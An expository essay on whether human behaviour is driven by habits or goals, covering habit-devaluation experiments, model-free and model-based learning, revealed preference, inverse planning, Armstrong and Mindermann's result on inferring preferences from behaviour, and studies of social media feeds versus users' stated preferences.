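The test is better at finding goals than at ruling them out. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, accepts that someone who stops was pursuing the reward. But someone who carries on may still want the reward a little, or want something else the action brings.

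### Two ways to learn

Computer scientists have described two kinds of learning that would produce these two results. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain how they work. A *model-free* learner stores a single value for each action, which sums up how well it has turned out so far. After each attempt, the learner moves that value part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

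V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored value, r is the reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each new experience counts. A *model-based* learner instead knows which actions lead to which outcomes. It values an action by looking ahead to its outcome and judging how good that outcome would be now.

Suppose a woman walks to a bakery every morning for a bun that is worth 10 to her, while staying at home is worth 3. One evening a neighbour tells her that the baker has retired and that the new buns are inedible, so the reward drops to zero. If α is 0.3, the two kinds of learner value the walk as follows:

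| Morning | Model-based learner | Model-free learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (stays at home) | 10 (goes) |
| 2 | 0 (stays at home) | 7 (goes) |
| 3 | 0 (stays at home) | 4.9 (goes) |
| 4 | 0 (stays at home) | 3.4 (goes) |
| 5 | 0 (stays at home) | 2.4 (stays at home) |

The model-based learner stops at once, without tasting a bad bun, while the model-free learner makes four wasted trips. The neighbour's news doesn't help her because her stored value of 10 contains no record of the buns that produced it.

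A purely model-free learner has no goal, because she doesn't represent the bun at all. But her habit began because the buns were good, and it fades once they aren't. Some habits may depend on reward even less. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, mention a model in which people repeat an action only because they have often done it before, regardless of the result. Someone with such a habit might keep walking to the bakery for months after the buns stopped being good.

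### Popcorn, running and moving house

In the best-known human study, Neal, Wood and colleagues gave people either fresh or stale popcorn in a cinema. Wood, Mazar and Neal report that people who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale. Those with a strong popcorn habit kept eating the stale popcorn, although they said they disliked it. But when people watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, even those with the habit ate less popcorn when it was stale.

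De Houwer suggests that regular popcorn eaters may have had a different goal, such as making a trip to the cinema feel complete, and put up with the taste for that reason. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that these people would then have said they liked the stale popcorn more. That doesn't follow, because a wedding guest can eat dry cake for the sake of the occasion and still say it is dry. The meeting-room results can't show whether habit or a goal was responsible either, because leaving the cinema removed both its cues and the occasion.

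Another experiment from the same project is more helpful because it disrupted an automatic movement without changing the setting. When regular popcorn eaters at a cinema had to use their non-dominant hand, they too ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. But changing hands may also have made them pay attention to what they were eating. Perhaps people with a habit still have the goal of eating something nice but don't check whether they are reaching it.

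Neal, Wood and others also studied runners, flashing words at them too briefly to notice and then testing how quickly they recognised words such as "jogging". Frequent runners were quicker after seeing the name of a place where they usually ran, but not after seeing the goal they had given for running. Only occasional runners were quicker after seeing their goals. A woman might therefore take up running to lose weight and later need only see the park to start running. However, recognising a word faster doesn't show that someone is more likely to run, and experiments with unnoticed cues have often failed to replicate.

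Wood, Mazar and Neal report that students with strong exercise habits kept exercising after changing university if the setting was similar, such as an indoor track at both universities, whether or not they strongly intended to exercise. If the setting had changed, only those with strong intentions carried on. Convenience doesn't explain why intentions mattered only when the setting changed, although a familiar kind of track is also more convenient. The reactive view similarly predicts that if the novelist's writers' circle moves to a different day and room, she will keep attending only if she strongly intends to.

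Habits can also support a goal when the intention to pursue it weakens. In a two-week study that Wood, Mazar and Neal describe, people wore devices that measured their movement. On days when they firmly intended to exercise, the strength of their exercise habit made no difference to how active they were. On days when their intentions were weak, people with stronger habits were more active. A habit may therefore be the reason someone eventually reaches a goal, even if no goal prompts the behaviour on a given day.

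### Five failures to create a habit

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, researchers should be able to create a habit in the laboratory. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done so with 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After one day of practice, people who had eaten their fill of a snack pressed less for it. After three days of practice, they kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times, between 2011 and 2016, to produce a similar effect:

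| What people worked for | Shorter practice | Longer practice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 2 sessions in one day | 12 sessions over three days |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 1 session | 6 sessions over three days |

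Longer practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any of these experiments. In the first, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to either wrist. When the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, people cut their responses on that side by 74%, and on the other side by only 2%. In the experiment with M&Ms and Fritos, which copied Tricomi's method closely, people who trained longer pressed an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for those who trained less, but they were just as ready to stop working for a snack they no longer wanted.

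Two other teams also failed to find that longer practice made people less flexible. Many of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of practice, and the teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that extra practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought it more likely that these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money as the reward, and devalued one reward by making it cost participants money. They found that 77% of the people who practised for three days clearly adjusted, compared with 56% of those who practised for one day, which is the reverse of what habit theory predicts. People who adjusted little tended to rate the devalued reward higher, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions.

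In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward the same but changed what produced it. At first, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. Later, not pressing earned coins 90% of the time. In the first of their three experiments, people had practised one response four times as much as another. Before the change, they made each response at about 90% of opportunities. Afterwards, they made the more practised one at 38% of opportunities and the other at 36%.

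These results count against the view that repetition alone makes human behaviour mindless. However, the participants had little else to think about, and most knew that something had changed. People may form habits in such experiments but be good at overriding them.

### Less than a second to respond

If people override their habits, the habits should reappear when there is no time to think. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised pressing a particular key for each of several unfamiliar letters, and then learned that some of the keys had changed. They could use the new keys when they had time, but went back to the old ones when they had to hurry. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar result from January 2025. People with more practice relied more on their old responses when they answered within about half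 a second to a second, but this difference had almost disappeared after two and a half seconds.

Using the wrong key is different from working for a reward one no longer wants. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Over six days, participants practised contacting four organisations by phone or bicycle on behalf of a character called Sam, who liked nature and meeting people. One group then learned that two of the organisations had changed how they wanted to be contacted. The other group learned that Sam was bored with either nature or people, and that participants should stop contacting the organisations that provided it.

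People in the first group often made the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, and did so 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds. In the second group, people correctly held back about 83% of the time even at the shortest delay, and more time didn't help. But rushed people are less likely to respond at all, and not responding is correct when a reward has lost its value. With this accounted for, extra time slightly reduced habit-like responses in the second group.

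Rafei and colleagues also found that people in the second group became worse at remembering which organisation provided what, with scores falling from 93% on the first day to 79% on the last. Those who remembered less tended to adjust less well. Practice may therefore make people inflexible partly because they forget what an action is for. Someone who has forgotten this could still want the right outcome but be unable to adjust when it changes.

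Few decisions in ordinary life take less than a second, but people are often tired or thinking about something else. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a study in which people had to use their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks, which tired them mentally. On those days they acted on their habits more, both helpful and unhelpful ones. People also report about six or seven slips a week, such as following an old routine when they meant to do something else. These slips are probably a small share of the times they act on habit, because people don't notice a habit when it does what they intended.

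### The dispute over goals

In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that every habit serves a goal. People do adjust their habits when a reward changes, but slowly, because they pay less attention to the consequences of something they do automatically. If a habit outlasts its original goal, Kruglanski and Szumowska think it probably now serves another one.

Slips are the hardest cases for Kruglanski and Szumowska. Suppose a man who drives to work every weekday sets off for the shops on Saturday and ends up in the office car park. They would say that getting into the car activated his goal of going to work, which overrode his goal of shopping. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, calls this kind of explanation elegant but doubts that it predicts anything different from the habit account. On both accounts, the situation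 set off behaviour that didn't serve what the man was trying to do.

Wood, Mazar and Neal's main reply is that however many goals researchers rule out, a defender of Kruglanski and Szumowska's view can always propose another. They also point out that a new setting weakens habits but leaves goals in place, while tiredness interferes with the pursuit of goals but leaves habits in place. If every habit depended on a goal, tiredness should interfere with habits too.

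De Houwer used the phrase "irrefutable claim" as a warning. He wrote that if further studies don't support a proposed goal, researchers should accept that the behaviour is a habit and not insist that some goal must lie behind it. His opponents, however, quoted the phrase as an admission that his side had made the same mistake.

The two sides also disagree about one set of data. In *Kicking the habit* (2018), De Houwer and colleagues had people press keys in response to pictures of fruit to earn points, then told them which responses would now earn points. People changed their responses, which suggested that they had wanted points all along. Earlier researchers had used a similar game to show that people kept responding after some of the fruit had lost its value. Wood, Mazar and Neal reanalysed the response times from the 2018 study and found that people were at first about a fifth of a second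 slower on the items designed to produce habits. They took this as a sign that people were holding back an old response. However, those items were also the most confusing, because the same fruit could be the signal for one key and the reward for the other.

De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood, Mazar and Neal had dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. They called the reanalysis misleading and said that a finer-grained analysis of the same data favours goals. One of them, Köster, had already proposed in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?* (2021) that people who make slips are pursuing a goal but retrieve the wrong information about how to reach it. On this account, a man who drives to his old address a week after moving house is trying to get home but misremembers where home is.

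In a 2024 review, *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, Wood argues that a familiar setting activates a habit directly. She therefore expects that trying to change people's intentions will do little to change their habits, and recommends changing the setting, rewarding a new habit, or making the old one harder. She also suggests that some researchers believe goals drive habits because people generally see their own habits that way. Even if that is why they believe it, it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

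William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings suggests a way to test such explanations. Someone with a goal looks for another route when the usual one is blocked. If the man driving on Saturday has the goal of getting to the office, he should take another route when the road is closed. But most drivers would probably stop, remember it was Saturday, and turn towards the shops. Köster's explanation does better on this test, because a man who thinks he is on his way home would follow the diversion to his old house. On Kruglanski and Szumowska's view, each slip would need a different goal, which researchers would have to name before closing the road.

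### How people explain their own habits

Mazar and Wood tested whether people notice their habits, in a study that Wood, Mazar and Neal summarise. Coffee drinkers first rated how much habit and tiredness led them to drink coffee. For a week they then reported, eight times a day, how tired they were, where they were, and whether they were drinking coffee. Habit and tiredness affected their coffee drinking about equally, but they had rated tiredness as much more influential. People still favoured tiredness when explaining a single cup, and when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

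They were right that tiredness mattered but wrong about how much, which fits the earlier finding that people can identify one of their motives without knowing how large a part it plays. People choosing between homes were accurate, but they had been deliberately weighing the things they later reported. A woman who fills the kettle because it is eleven hasn't weighed anything, so she may have to guess how much each motive mattered.

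In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) propose that people can infer their goals from their habits. A man who notices that he always takes the stairs may conclude that he cares about his fitness. Fitness may have been his reason for starting, but it may have little to do with why he takes the stairs today.

Some philosophers would say that such a man can still be acting for a reason. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain kind of question "Why?" applies to it, even if the person didn't deliberate first. A woman who fastens her seat belt while talking to her daughter can say "in case we crash" if asked why, without having to work it out. But if someone asks the man in the office car park why he drove there, he will say that he didn't mean to. Anscombe observed that when people's actions don't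 match their intentions in this way, the mistake is in what they did, not in their idea of what they were doing.

Psychologists who say that habits run without goals are making a claim about what happens in the mind just before the action. Wood, Mazar and Neal accept that a seat-belt habit can be consistent with a goal of safety, and deny only that people activate the goal every time they reach for the belt. Anscombe could agree, but her view leaves open Davidson's question of whether a person acts because of the reason she has. A woman may have a good reason to wear a seat belt and still reach for it only because she has sat down in a car. If she would stop wearing it after learning that it was faulty, perhaps after reaching for it a few more times, then the goal of safety still has some influence on what she does.

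### Mixtures of planning and habit

The woman with the seat belt acts partly from planning and partly from habit, and experiments suggest that most people do the same. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a study using a game now known as the *two-step task*. The player first chooses between two pictures. One leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. On the second screen the player makes another choice, which may win money.

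Suppose a player picks the "blue" picture, lands on the green screen by chance, and wins. A model-free learner would pick the same picture again because it won, while a model-based learner would switch to the other picture because it leads to the green screen more often. Daw and colleagues found signs of both in people's choices. Winning made players more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when they had reached the second screen by the unusual route. Some of what looks like model-free learning may again come from confusion. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people planned almost all the time when given clearer instructions.

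A rat can act from habit and from planning within a few seconds. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full, they kept pressing the lever but mostly didn't pull the chain. Drummond and Niv suggest that the brain relies on either planning or stored values, depending on which system's estimates are more certain. Planning is more reliable when the outcome is only a step away, and stored values become more reliable with experience.

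They also mention that the brain may average the two estimates. For the woman with the bakery, that would give:

value of going = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

Here w is the weight she gives to planning. If w is 1, she never goes for an inedible bun, and if it is 0, she goes four times. If w is 0.5, going is worth 5 on the first morning, 3.5 on the second and 2.45 on the third. Staying home is worth 3, so she makes two wasted trips.

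An observer would see her adjust slowly. Kruglanski and Szumowska describe a habit that serves a goal this way, and Wood would expect the same behaviour from a habit and a goal working against each other. A planner who only half believed her neighbour might also make two trips. This overlap helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long, and why measures of response speed or memory are more useful than counts of how often people persist.

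The contrast between planning and reacting is also less sharp over longer periods. In the full version of the model-free rule, a learner updates an action's value using both the immediate reward and the stored value of the situation it leads to:

V ← V + α(r + V of the next situation − V)

The value of a reward can therefore spread back to earlier steps. After enough mornings, putting on her shoes comes to have value for the woman, although she has never received a bun just for doing that. A reactive agent can learn in this way to do things that are rewarded only later, without foreseeing anything.

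Learning by repetition requires going through the whole sequence many times. A student may learn this way to go to the library after breakfast, but she will choose a degree only once or twice in her life. She can't base that choice on how her own earlier attempts turned out, so she has to think ahead about the results or copy somebody else.

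## Whether goals can be read off behaviour

A student chooses a degree only once or twice, so researchers can't train her to choose it, take away the reward and see whether she carries on. They usually have to infer her goal from what she does. Economists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have each developed a method for this. All three methods depend on assumptions about how people get from goals to actions, which researchers can't get just by watching people for longer.

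### Preferences from choices

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices alone. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s. If a woman buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she reveals that she prefers tea, whatever she says about coffee.

Economists value the idea that behaviour reveals goals because people's choices often don't match what they say. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order a cheap burger at every meal. Others say they want independent bookshops in their town, then buy their books online. The bookshop example is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because one customer's order won't save a shop. Someone can want the shop to survive and still buy a cheaper book elsewhere, and might vote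 for a small town tax to keep it open.

Choices also show what someone picks but not why. The novelist prefers her writers' circle to an evening at home, but that preference is consistent with all three explanations of her Tuesdays. People also sometimes choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warn in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone who fails to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

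The economist Bryan Caplan applies revealed preference even to compulsions. He argues that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps washing their hands would stop if a gunman threatened them, so they wash because they prefer to. In the comments on Alexander's 2009 post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, one reader replied that a man with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another defended Caplan by suggesting that people with the disorder want to be unusually certain that their hands are clean. But a reader with the disorder described having to touch a red dish on the way out of the back door, or else worrying that their mother would die, despite knowing that the dish made no difference. An economist could still say that this reader prefers to touch the dish, but another commenter observed that, by that standard, a willow prefers to lean with the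 wind.

### Goals that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed ascribing whatever goals and beliefs best predict what something will do, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*. Alexander illustrates how useful this is with the strategy game Civilization IV. He has never seen the program that controls the computer's side, and couldn't work out its next move by hand if he had. But he can predict that it will attack a city he leaves undefended on the border, because capturing cities would help it win.

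This can work even when the agent has no such goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the Portia spider, which takes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of the prey. Experiments have found that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it seems to study the ground and plan a route. An observer who assumed that it had a plan would usually be right about where it would go, but would probably be wrong if somebody painted misleading lines on the obstacles, much as holograms mislead Alexander's robot.

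Successfully predicting an agent's behaviour in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it has a goal. Sensible adjustment to changed conditions is better evidence. When a predator comes near a piping plover's young, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. Okasha reports that the plover changes its display according to where the predator is and how it moves, and that the researcher Carolyn Ristau takes this as evidence that the bird really wants to lead the predator away. Okasha doubts that anyone can write down a complete behavioural test for goals, and thinks some judgement will always be necessary.

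### Running a plan backwards

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a mathematical version of this reasoning in 2009, called *inverse planning*. A person who is planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts with what the person did and works back to the goal, using a standard rule of probability:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the behaviour. The middle term is how likely the person would be to act this way if they had that goal. The observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 100% to get how likely each goal is now.

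To fill in the middle term, the observer needs a rule for how people choose. A common one makes better actions likelier but allows for mistakes:

P(action) = e^(value of that action) ÷ the sum of e^(value) for every available action

Here e is about 2.72. Suppose a man keeps staying late at work. A colleague thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants a promotion and a 30% chance that he wants to avoid going home. Going home on time has a value of 0. Staying late has a value of 2 if it serves his goal and −2 if it doesn't, because the work is dull. The rule then gives an 88% chance that he stays when staying serves his goal, and 12% when it doesn't.

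| | Wants a promotion | Wants to avoid home |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's first estimate | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that he stays late on a given evening | 88% | 88% |
| Estimate after ten late evenings | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that he stays late after somebody else gets the promotion | 12% | 88% |
| Estimate after one such evening | 24% | 76% |

Both goals make the first ten evenings equally likely, so the colleague learns nothing from them about which goal is driving the behaviour, but she learns a great deal from a single late evening after the announcement.

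It tells her much less if the man hasn't heard the news. *Conditional revealed preference* recommends treating someone's preferences as part of a wider model of them, which should also predict what they would do with different information. The colleague therefore has to work out what he believes as well as what he wants.

People who start with different opinions may also disagree for some time. A friend who was 99% sure that the man wanted a promotion would still be 93% sure after the first late evening following the announcement, but only 20% sure after the third. This may partly explain why cynics and trusting people draw such different conclusions from the same behaviour.

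The method can also compare only the goals that the observer has thought of. The man might be earning overtime to pay for a wedding, or he might have no goal in staying and do it out of habit, having stayed every evening for a year. To separate habit from a wish to avoid home, the colleague could wait for an evening when the building closes early. The man will probably go home if he works late only out of habit, but go somewhere else, such as a pub, if he dreads going home.

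### When people make the same mistake every day

The rule for choosing treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man wants to give up smoking, and the observer thinks that someone with that goal has a 12% chance of giving in on any day. If he smokes ten days in a row, the chance of this under the rule is less than one in a billion, so the observer will wrongly conclude that he never wanted to stop.

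Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that avoids this error by estimating people's biases and preferences together. If the smoker gives too much weight to immediate rewards, he may throw away his cigarettes every morning and buy more every afternoon. Someone who simply wanted to smoke would have no reason to throw them away. An observer who allows for such a bias can explain both actions, but has to know in advance which kinds of bias to look for.

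### Why behaviour fits every goal

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could do without such assumptions. They were interested in whether an artificial intelligence could learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer. They divide a person into a set of goals and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those goals into actions, including all of the person's biases:

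planner(goals) = behaviour

The observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, every set of goals fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Whatever the goals, a planner that ignores them and always produces the observed behaviour would fit.

A less artificial planner causes the same trouble. The man who stays late might want a promotion and always choose the best way to get it. Or he might want *not* to get a promotion and always choose the worst way to avoid it:

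| | Value of staying late | Value of going home | What he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a promotion, always picks the best action | 2 | 0 | Stays late |
| Wants the opposite, always picks the worst action | −2 | 0 | Stays late |

Waiting for the announcement doesn't help here. Once somebody else has the promotion, the values of staying change to −2 and 2, and both men go home.

Nobody would take the second description seriously, but it is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, turning someone's goals into their opposites and making the planner fail instead of succeed adds little more than two minus signs. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, therefore gives little reason to reject the second description.

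Other absurd descriptions are simpler still. Any combination of goals and planner contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. These come close to that limit:

- The person has no goals, and the planner is just a list of what they do.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
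- The person's only goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always fail.

Describing people as having no goals is an extreme version of the reactive view, and describing them as always achieving their goals is an extreme version of revealed preference. Both descriptions are simple largely because they don't allow for mistakes, so their simplicity is no reason to believe them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such descriptions are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible description is more complicated. It would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a sensible description. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite,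 Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even if the sensible description were as simple as the others, simplicity alone would not pick it out.

### Assumptions that help

People are nevertheless quite good at telling what others want, and often agree about it. When a man slips on the ice, nobody thinks he was trying to fall over. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

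One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out explaining someone's behaviour as constant failure. Researchers rely on it in the experiments on habits too, when they ignore the possibility that someone who works for snacks hates them and is very bad at avoiding them. Another assumption is that people have broadly similar goals, so few want to be cold or despised. Neither assumption settles harder cases, such as whether someone works long hours to get a promotion or to avoid being at home, since both goals are ordinary.

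The theorem also concerns only what can be learned from behaviour. Someone who read the program of Alexander's robot would find no representation of a world without blue things. Brain research might one day provide similar evidence about people, although researchers would still have to decide which brain patterns count as a goal.

### Fact or projection

Okasha asks whether statements about goals describe facts. Biologists say a salmon's goal is to reach the stream where it was born, and some have described a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed too. On a *projectivist* view, the only important thing these cases have in common is that they remind people of someone trying to do something. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people tend to see purposes where there are none, which gives this view some support.

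The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goals by behaviour. In his account, a system with a goal can reach it by different routes and keeps correcting its course when something disturbs it. Okasha thinks definitions of this kind fail. It is hard to make them exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. They are also hard to apply to a salmon whose home stream has dried up, because it is heading for something that no longer exists. People are a problem for these definitions too, because they certainly seem to have goals but often change their minds or give up.

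Okasha thinks the most promising alternative is that an agent has a goal if something inside it represents the outcome and helps to cause its behaviour. On this view, a claim about someone's goal can be false even if it predicts their behaviour well. A man who behaves just as he would if he were after his manager's job does not have that goal unless he represents getting the job and acts partly because of that representation.

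Some people doubt that anything in the brain fits this description. The ethologist David McFarland argued that even humans have no real goals, and that natural selection has made them believe they do. Okasha is more sympathetic to Dennett's view that no sharp line separates real goals from apparent ones, but he points out that some cases can still be clear. A woman who has spent three years saving for a house clearly has a real goal, while the goal people see in the Portia spider's planned route is clearly their own projection.

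A person's goals also have to fit together reasonably well if we are to read them off behaviour. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a sheep. The ant looks for food as usual, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. No single goal explains everything the ant does. Okasha thinks that if a person's actions conflicted badly enough, we could no longer say what they were trying to achieve. Few people are that divided, but a man who throws his cigarettes away every morning and buys more every afternoon has a milder conflict of this kind.

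### Words as evidence

Some of Alexander's readers pointed out that an observer can ask people what they want, which isn't possible with his robot. The theorem still applies, because answering is also behaviour. A man who says he wants a promotion might want to avoid one and always say the reverse of what he wants. His answer helps only if the observer assumes something about how often people in his position know what they want and report it truthfully.

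Suppose the colleague asks the man why he stays late. She thinks that if he wants a promotion, there is a 95% chance he will say so. If he is avoiding home, she thinks there is still an 80% chance he will say he wants a promotion, because it is less embarrassing. If he gives that answer, her estimate that he wants a promotion should rise only from 70% to 73%. But suppose he says he can't face going home. If she thinks 20% of people avoiding home would admit it, and only 1% of people who wanted a promotion would say that, her estimate that he is avoiding home should rise from 30% to 90%.

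What someone says is most informative when they would be unlikely to say it if it were false. Researchers can also check how far to trust people's answers in a particular area by comparing those answers with what people choose, as they have done with choices between rented homes.

### What people say they want online

Social media companies mostly infer what people want to see from what they click on, share, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well posts chosen this way match what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each post, whether they wanted to see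 others like it.

Users rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the posts in the other set, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the other set's political posts. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So people were spending extra time on a selection of posts they only slightly preferred, and whose political content they liked less.

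This comparison is between what people said and what an algorithm chose for them, not what they clicked on themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied people's own actions on the same site, by then renamed X. They asked people about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. They then calculated how well the posts that people responded to matched the values those people said they held:

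| Action | Average correlation for Democrats | Average correlation for Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes, reposts and the accounts they followed (0.30) fitted their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, probably because people often reply to posts because they disagree with them. Someone who writes three angry replies about a new tax may want to win the argument, not to see more posts in favour of the tax. If the algorithm treats her replies as a sign that she wants more of these posts, the inference is wrong, and her behaviour doesn't contradict her stated values.

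Epstein and colleagues note that X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect that this is partly why the posts it promoted tended to conflict with users' values (−0.15), but they haven't tested whether replies cause this. Their data on people's own actions cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies are only about 7% of such actions.

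Milli and colleagues also ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. There were only about twenty posts to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Still, the posts people say they want on reflection aren't necessarily fairer than the ones they click on.

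### Which preference is the real one

Even when people agree about what someone says and does, they can disagree about what that person really wants. Caplan suspects that much talk about poor self-control is for show. A drunk who has lost his wife and children may simply prefer drinking. He will get more pity by calling himself a fool than by admitting that preference, and he can keep drinking either way. Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory. His Naive Theory is that the man really wants to stop, but something outside his conscious control overrides that wish.

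Alexander argues that the theories describe the same facts, provided the cynic accepts that the drunk believes his own excuses. In both theories, conscious thoughts determine what the drunk says and unconscious processes determine what he does. The theories differ only on whether to identify him with his conscious thoughts or his unconscious processes. This is a real-life case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The Naive Theory combines a goal of sobriety with a planner that often fails, and the Cynic's Theory combines a goal of drinking with a planner that succeeds and makes excuses.

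The theories may differ more than Alexander allows. If the man could secretly take a pill that removed his desire to drink, the Naive Theory suggests he would take it, and the Cynic's Theory suggests he would find a reason not to. Alexander has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which is some evidence for the Naive Theory. But one of his readers admitted to avoiding such techniques for fear they might work, so each theory may be right about some people.

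Alexander sides with conscious goals because, he argues, conscious minds can reason, care about morality and have experiences, whereas unconscious processes can't. His own unconscious processes, for example, make him nervous in supposedly haunted houses, although he doesn't believe in ghosts. One critic asked how he knew that his conscious mind was the more rational and moral part, when the only evidence was his conscious mind's opinion. Alexander replied that the same objection would count against every belief, including belief in evolution. This is a good reply to the general objection, but his examples show only that some unconscious impulses are foolish, and the Twitter users' considered preferences suggest that conscious goals can be unfair.

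Hanson, whom Alexander had initially taken for a cynic, said he did not think the unconscious side was right either. He wanted people to make peace between their conflicting parts. In *Prefer Peace*, he argues that neither side is strong enough to win outright, and that each can expect to gain more from compromise than from fighting. Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some people are better at fighting than at compromise, and that it takes only one side to start a conflict. A reader answered that if fighting wastes something, and neither side overestimates its chances, some deal always leaves both better off.

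Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and is torn between writing and watching television. She wastes two hours arguing with herself, writes for five and watches television for three. If she settled on six hours of writing and four of television, she would have more of both. But this assumes that both sides would keep to the deal. If Alexander is right that urges can't bargain, Hanson's compromise is a plan that she makes on her own.

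Another reader thought the division was a mistake, and that people have a single set of preferences which they satisfy by both speaking and acting. On this view, the drunk wants to drink and also wants people not to think he prefers drinking to his family, so he drinks and says he is sorry. This avoids having to decide which self is real, but it makes his apology look more calculated than it may be. He might also want his family back, and be sorry because he has lost them.

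Which preference matters can also depend on why somebody is asking. Alexander describes a wealthy woman who belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but can't bring herself to give up her large car. A car dealer should ignore her memberships and look at what she drives. But a politician who concluded from her car that she would oppose the tax would probably lose her vote.
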